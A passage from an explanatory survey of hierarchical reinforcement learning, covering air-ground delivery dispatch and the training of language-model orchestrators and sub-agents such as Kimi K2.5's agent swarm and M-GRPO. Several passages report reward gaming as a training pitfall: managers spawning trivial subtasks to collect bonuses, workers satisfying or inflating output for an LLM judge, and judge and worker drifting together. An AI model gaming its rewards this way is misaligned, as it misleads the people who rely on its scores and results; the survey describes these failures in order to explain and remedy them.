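*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* presents HRL4AG, which dispatches orders to a mixed fleet of drones and ground vehicles. Drones fly straight and avoid traffic, but their batteries limit their range. Ground vehicles can go further but get stuck on congested roads.

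The system first removes impossible pairs of orders and vehicles, such as a drone that could not reach a charging station after the delivery. The manager then gives each order a probability of going by air or by ground. One worker for drones and another for ground vehicles score the remaining pairs, and the system assigns the pairs with the highest scores. The hierarchy splits a single dispatch decision into parts, with both levels acting at every step, and the vehicles make no decisions.

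The worker's reward is

r(worker) = r(task) + α r(intrinsic)

where α sets the weight of obedience. The task reward gives 1.5 for each order matched to a vehicle, 3 for each pickup and 10 for each delivery, plus smaller terms for completing matched orders and for acting early. The intrinsic reward is positive if the order goes by the mode that the manager favoured, and negative otherwise. As with other mixed rewards, the worker gains by overruling the manager whenever the extra task reward it expects outweighs the penalty for disobeying.

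The researchers replayed real order records from Shanghai and Chengdu with 30 to 50 simulated vehicles, half of them drones. The table gives the number of deliveries, averaged over five runs:

| | 30 vehicles | 40 vehicles | 50 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, HRL4AG | 30 ± 3 | 36 ± 3 | 39 ± 2 |
| Shanghai, best other method | 22 ± 2 | 29 ± 3 | 31 ± 3 |
| Chengdu, HRL4AG | 76 ± 5 | 85 ± 5 | 88 ± 7 |
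| Chengdu, best other method | 59 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 | 71 ± 4 |

HRL4AG made 24 to 36 per cent more deliveries than the runner-up, which in Chengdu was a rule-based method that groups orders. With 50 vehicles in Shanghai, HRL4AG needed 0.35 seconds of computing per simulated run, against 12 to 37 seconds for the other methods. Without the manager, it needed 22 seconds.

The lead in deliveries is harder to attribute to the hierarchy. Performance fell when the researchers removed the intrinsic reward, and fell further when they removed the rewards for intermediate steps such as pickups. It is unclear whether the competing learners, which the researchers adapted from other dispatch problems, also received those rewards.

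The replay also differs from real delivery work. The Chengdu records come from a paper on ride-hailing, so the "orders" were probably requests for passenger rides. The task reward doesn't account for energy use or detours, which a delivery company would have to pay for.

### Borders that already exist

In all three applications, the task had natural divisions before anyone trained a network. Warehouses have aisles, cities have districts, and some vehicles fly while others don't. The designer can name each subgoal in a word or two and easily check whether a worker has followed it. Workstations provided similar divisions for the factory vehicles of the early 2000s, as passes and sets do in volleyball. None of these systems needs to discover subgoals, which was the hard part for FuN and HIRO.

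A good border also lets workers on one side mostly ignore those on the other. The normalised cut measures this directly. AFMRL's results suggest that the border's position matters, and a district that looks obvious on the map may be the wrong way to group workers at rush hour.

But a regular layout also helps the hierarchy's competitors. North-south and east-west fit a square grid perfectly, yet FMA2C lost to a fixed timer on the grid, and the greedy rule did best. Nguyen and colleagues think simple rules are enough there because the layout is so regular. Learning helped more on Ingolstadt's irregular streets, where compass directions describe much less accurately where the cars are going.

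## How are teams of language models trained as managers and workers?

The workers in a warehouse or at a road junction follow orders from a short list. A language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, can follow an order written as a sentence, such as "find out when each of these companies was founded". It can act by writing commands that run a web search, open a page or execute code. One model can therefore write orders for others to carry out. Researchers usually call the manager in such a team an orchestrator or main agent, and the workers sub-agents.

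Many of these teams get their hierarchy from prompts and ordinary software rather than from training. A developer writes each role into a prompt, the text a model receives before it starts, and the software passes messages between the models. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with up to 16 workers, the software swaps a worker's prompt and tools at each assignment, so the same worker can browse the web for one task and review other findings in the next. Outsiders can't always tell whether a team's coordination was trained. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes parallel agents but does not disclose whether reinforcement learning shaped their coordination.

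*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a manager that receives a task and repeatedly picks a worker and the earlier outputs that worker may see. The worker returns a new output, and each call has a cost. The manager can stop at any time, and the collected outputs then earn a task reward between 0 and 1. A single call may take the worker dozens of steps, but it is one decision for the manager, like choosing an option in hierarchical reinforcement learning.

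### Kimi K2.5 trains only the manager

Kimi K2.5 is a language model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It can run as an "agent swarm", in which one copy of the model manages others. Moonshot describes the training in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Besides the usual tools for searching, browsing and running code, the manager has one tool that creates a worker from a name and a description of its role, and another that assigns a task to a worker. Training then works like this:

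1. The manager receives a task that is hard to finish one step at a time, such as consulting many separate sources. The prompt does not tell it to delegate.
2. At each stage, it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of workers.
3. The workers run in parallel, and each returns a single message. They are copies of earlier versions of the model, and training never changes them.
4. The manager gives its final answer, and the system computes a reward and updates the manager.

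The system makes several attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the average, which replaces the critic. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75. The update then makes the manager's text from each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.25, and its text from the failed attempt less likely, with a weight of −0.75.

The update gives equal weight to everything the manager wrote in an attempt, so a pointless order in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the order that led to the answer. The workers' text isn't used in the update, and the number of workers doesn't matter either, because each attempt yields one record to learn from whether it used three workers or fifty.

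The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish) + r(task)

The last term is the task reward. Managers trained on that reward alone often do all the work themselves, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. One likely reason is that the model has had much more practice working alone, so it seldom tries anything else. The first term therefore rewards the manager for starting workers.

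But this bonus can lead to the opposite failure, *spurious parallelism*, in which the manager starts many workers without dividing the task sensibly. The middle term, the share of subtasks that the workers finish, is meant to discourage this, but a manager could raise that share by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so a manager eventually gains nothing from exploiting either bonus.

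Moonshot also limits how long an attempt may take, and measures this in *critical steps*:

critical steps = Σ ( manager's steps + steps of the slowest worker ), summed over stages

Suppose the task is to look up 12 companies, each lookup takes ten steps, and the manager needs one step to delegate and one to write the answer:

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Manager looks up everything | 121 | 121 |
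| 4 workers, one of which gets 9 companies | 122 | 92 |
| 3 workers with 4 companies each | 122 | 42 |
| 12 workers with 1 company each | 122 | 12 |
| 24 workers, two for each company | 242 | 12 |

With a limit of 50 critical steps, a manager cannot finish if it works alone or divides the work badly. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which does not count the extra computing used by duplicate workers that bring no benefit.

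### How much better is the swarm than one agent?

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web, and in WideSearch, they compile long lists of items. Moonshot's own test includes bulk downloads and tasks that require reading more than 100 documents.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
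| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Part of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp came from how the single agent was scored. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context), and the single agent automatically failed any question on which it exceeded the limit. When Moonshot let it discard its history and continue, its score rose to 74.9, 3.5 points behind the swarm. Much of the swarm's benefit seems to come from information hiding. Each worker reads its own pages and passes on only the result, so the manager's context fills up slowly. Moonshot also describes the swarm as a way of managing context.

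The gain in speed is easier to attribute to the team. To reach a given score on WideSearch, the swarm needed between a third and slightly under a quarter of the single agent's time, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. One would expect this when a task splits into independent lookups.

These comparisons don't equalise the total amount of work. On BrowseComp, the manager could take only 15 steps, but each worker it started could take 100. The comparisons also don't show how much the training contributed, because the benchmark results include no untrained manager with the same tools. However, accuracy on the training tasks rose during training, as did the number of workers running in parallel.

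The announcement on Kimi's website gives limits of 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls, which a later version, K2.6, raised to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these figures as company claims about deployment and points out that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. Academic experiments mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps, so their findings about credit assignment may not hold at Moonshot's scale.

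### M-GRPO trains the workers too

Moonshot keeps its workers fixed because training both levels together can be unstable, and because a wrong final answer does not mean that every worker did badly. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) train a manager and a worker together despite these difficulties. Their method, M-GRPO, extends group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same question much as Moonshot does but also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

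The manager and the worker begin as copies of the same 30-billion-parameter model and then learn separately. The manager plans, calls the worker as often as it likes, and writes the answer. The worker searches the web and visits pages. Training starts with easy questions, which mainly teach both models to produce output in the right format, and then moves on to hard ones. For each question:

1. The team makes eight attempts.
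2. The manager's reward for an attempt is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct answer.
3. The worker's reward for each call is 0.1 for a valid format, plus 0.4 if the manager's final answer was correct, plus up to 0.5 from another language model that judges how well the worker did the subtask.
4. The manager's advantage compares its eight rewards with one another. The worker's advantage compares its calls from all eight attempts.

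Output in an invalid format earns nothing at either level.

Attempts contain different numbers of calls, but the training software needs batches of a fixed size. Hong and colleagues set the number at eight calls per attempt because about 99 per cent of their attempts have eight or fewer. If an attempt has fewer than eight, the system copies some of its calls at random, and if it has more, the system drops some.

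To see the effect, take two attempts and a target of two calls each. The first attempt gave the right answer after three calls, and the system has dropped one of them. The second gave the wrong answer after one call, which the system copies:

| Record | Final answer | Judge's score | Worker's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1, call A | Right | 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.70 |
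| Attempt 1, call B | Right | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Attempt 2, call C | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5 | −0.73 |
| Attempt 2, copy of C | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.73 |

Call C was much better work than call B, but it gets the larger penalty because the final answer was wrong, and the copy makes the penalty count twice. Hong and colleagues warn that giving the final answer too much weight can cause this kind of noise. They argue that with too little weight, workers would learn to satisfy the judge in ways that don't help the team. They call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial, but keep it fixed in their main experiments.

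Pooling the calls also creates a problem that they do not discuss. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, which makes sense when all the attempts answer the same question. Here the worker's calls may be for quite different subtasks, so a worker given a hard subtask will tend to score below average however well it does.

The team in which both models learned earned the highest rewards in training, followed by a team with a fixed worker and then a single agent with the worker's tools. M-GRPO also beat both alternatives on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. The single agent is a reasonable baseline because it started from the same model, but it had half the hardware and no judge to score its intermediate work. The benchmark scores are averages over three test runs of each trained model, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary if the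 training were repeated.

I doubt that these results settle whether Moonshot was wrong to freeze its workers. M-GRPO's worker had its own reward and seldom received more than eight calls, which makes credit assignment far easier than with 100 workers. Other researchers have tried both arrangements. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the manager, while *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor over fixed workers and also tests a version that trains both. *DynaFlow* (2026) also trains only the manager, but it uses imitation of a teacher model's successful plans instead of reinforcement learning.

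Another approach trains only the worker and keeps the manager fixed. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search worker whose reward is a fixed model's accuracy with the worker's documents minus its accuracy with documents from an ordinary search. The worker earns nothing for a question that the fixed model would have answered correctly anyway. This reward measures the worker's contribution more directly than M-GRPO's share of the final result.

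### What changes when subgoals are sentences

Keeping the workers fixed is an old way to deal with non-stationarity, but it limited the performance of HIRO's ant on harder tasks, which required new skills. Freezing a language model does less harm because the model can already search, read and summarise before the team's training begins, though M-GRPO's results suggest that freezing still reduces performance.

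The subgoals also have a meaning before the models are trained together, because both models can already use English. In FMH, the designer had to specify which landmark each message selected, and in FuN, the manager and worker had to learn what a direction meant. The language models' subgoals resemble the named subtasks of MAXQ, except that no designer has to list them and the manager can generate subtasks that nobody foresaw.

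The manager can also create the workers. In *SwarmBench*'s (2026) definition of an agent swarm, the manager creates workers during the task and can give them different roles, tools and underlying models. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, the manager had to summarise 24 hours of video from a game, stored in 32 files. It created one worker per file, then nine more to cut clips, and built a web page from the results. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), an order specifies the new worker's subgoal, background information, tools and budget. Earlier managers chose from a fixed set of workers and usually could not control what those workers could see.

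Subgoals written as sentences have no simple measure of distance. HIRO's worker could earn more for each step towards a position, but no simple formula measures how close a worker is to finding out who founded a company. Training therefore relies on known answers, on whether the worker finished, or on the judgement of a second language model. That judgement is the weakest of the three signals, and it is easier to manipulate than feedback from a maze. Zhang warns that when the judge and the worker come from the same family of models, the two can drift together until the judge's scores carry no information.

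### Managers that delegate too little or too much

Serial collapse and spurious parallelism are failures of the manager. Workers and judges bring others, and the usual response is to change what earns a reward. The table combines Moonshot's remedies with others that Zhang describes:

| Failure | Change to the reward |
|---|---|
| The manager does everything itself | A temporary bonus for starting workers |
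| The manager starts useless workers | A temporary reward for finished subtasks, and a limit on critical steps |
| A worker does little but shares the team's reward | A reward for each worker's estimated contribution |
| A worker makes needless tool calls | Credit for a call only if the final result is good |
| Agents write longer messages to impress a judge | A reward for resolving the question, whatever the length |

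Subtracting a penalty from the task reward for each call discourages needless delegation more directly than Moonshot's temporary rewards do. If the penalty is 0.05, a call that raises the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 90 per cent is worth making, but one that raises it from 80 to 82 per cent is not. *E³-Orch* rewards the manager for performance, low cost and plans that its workers can execute. Setting the penalty too high, however, would bring back serial collapse.

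Deciding when to stop matters for the same reason. None of the 84 works that Zhang had collected by May 2026 explicitly trained this decision, but later designs, including *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, list stopping among the manager's possible actions.

A reward for a whole attempt still doesn't show which of the manager's orders was the mistake. *COLLATOR* (2026) addresses this by changing one part of the manager's plan and comparing the results. If a plan with a fact-checking worker earns 0.9 and the same plan without one earns 0.7, the difference of 0.2 is credited only to the words that specified the fact-checker. This signal is much more specific than Moonshot's, but every comparison requires running the team again.

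### A small team with a large teacher

A language model can also help train a hierarchy without being part of it. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) trains a manager and a worker (called an "employee" in the paper) with only 11 million parameters in total. The pair plays TextCraft, a text version of *Minecraft* in which the player gathers materials and combines them in the right order to make a target item. The only reward comes at the end.

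Before training, a large language model looks once at 50 example games. It writes a short program that divides any game into subgoals, such as "have six birch planks", and another that checks whether the player has reached a subgoal. The employee first imitates the examples, then practises reaching subgoals in a learned model of the game. The manager also begins by imitation, then practises with the trained employee and learns from the sequences of subgoals that led to the target item, with more weight on shorter sequences.

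SCOPE succeeded in 56 per cent of games, compared with 52 per cent for ADaPT, a hierarchy that consults the language model GPT-3.5 throughout the game. SCOPE took 3 seconds per game, while ADaPT took 164. With the stronger GPT-4o, ADaPT reached 58 per cent. The comparison mostly shows that a small model trained for one game can match a general model at that game, since SCOPE learned from about 500,000 example games and ADaPT's language model had no such training.

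The tests on SCOPE itself are more informative about hierarchies:

| Version | Games won (%) |
|---|---|
| Subgoals designed by hand | 58 |
| SCOPE | 56 |
| No hierarchy | 28 |
| Employee follows a fixed list of sensible subgoals | 24 |
| A quarter of the item names in the subgoals swapped | 9 |

The flat agent had the same design and type of training as the employee, so the two were more closely matched than in most comparisons of hierarchies with flat learners. But the flat agent lacked the subgoal checker, which gave the employee many more chances to earn a reward.

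With a fixed list of sensible subgoals, the team did slightly worse than the flat agent, because one failure by the employee could ruin the rest of the plan. An employee that reaches each subgoal 90 per cent of the time completes a series of five only 59 per cent of the time. A trained manager learned which subgoals its employee could reach and chose others when the employee failed. But when Lu and colleagues swapped a quarter of the item names, so that some subgoals named the wrong items, even a trained manager won only a third as many games as the agent with no subgoals.
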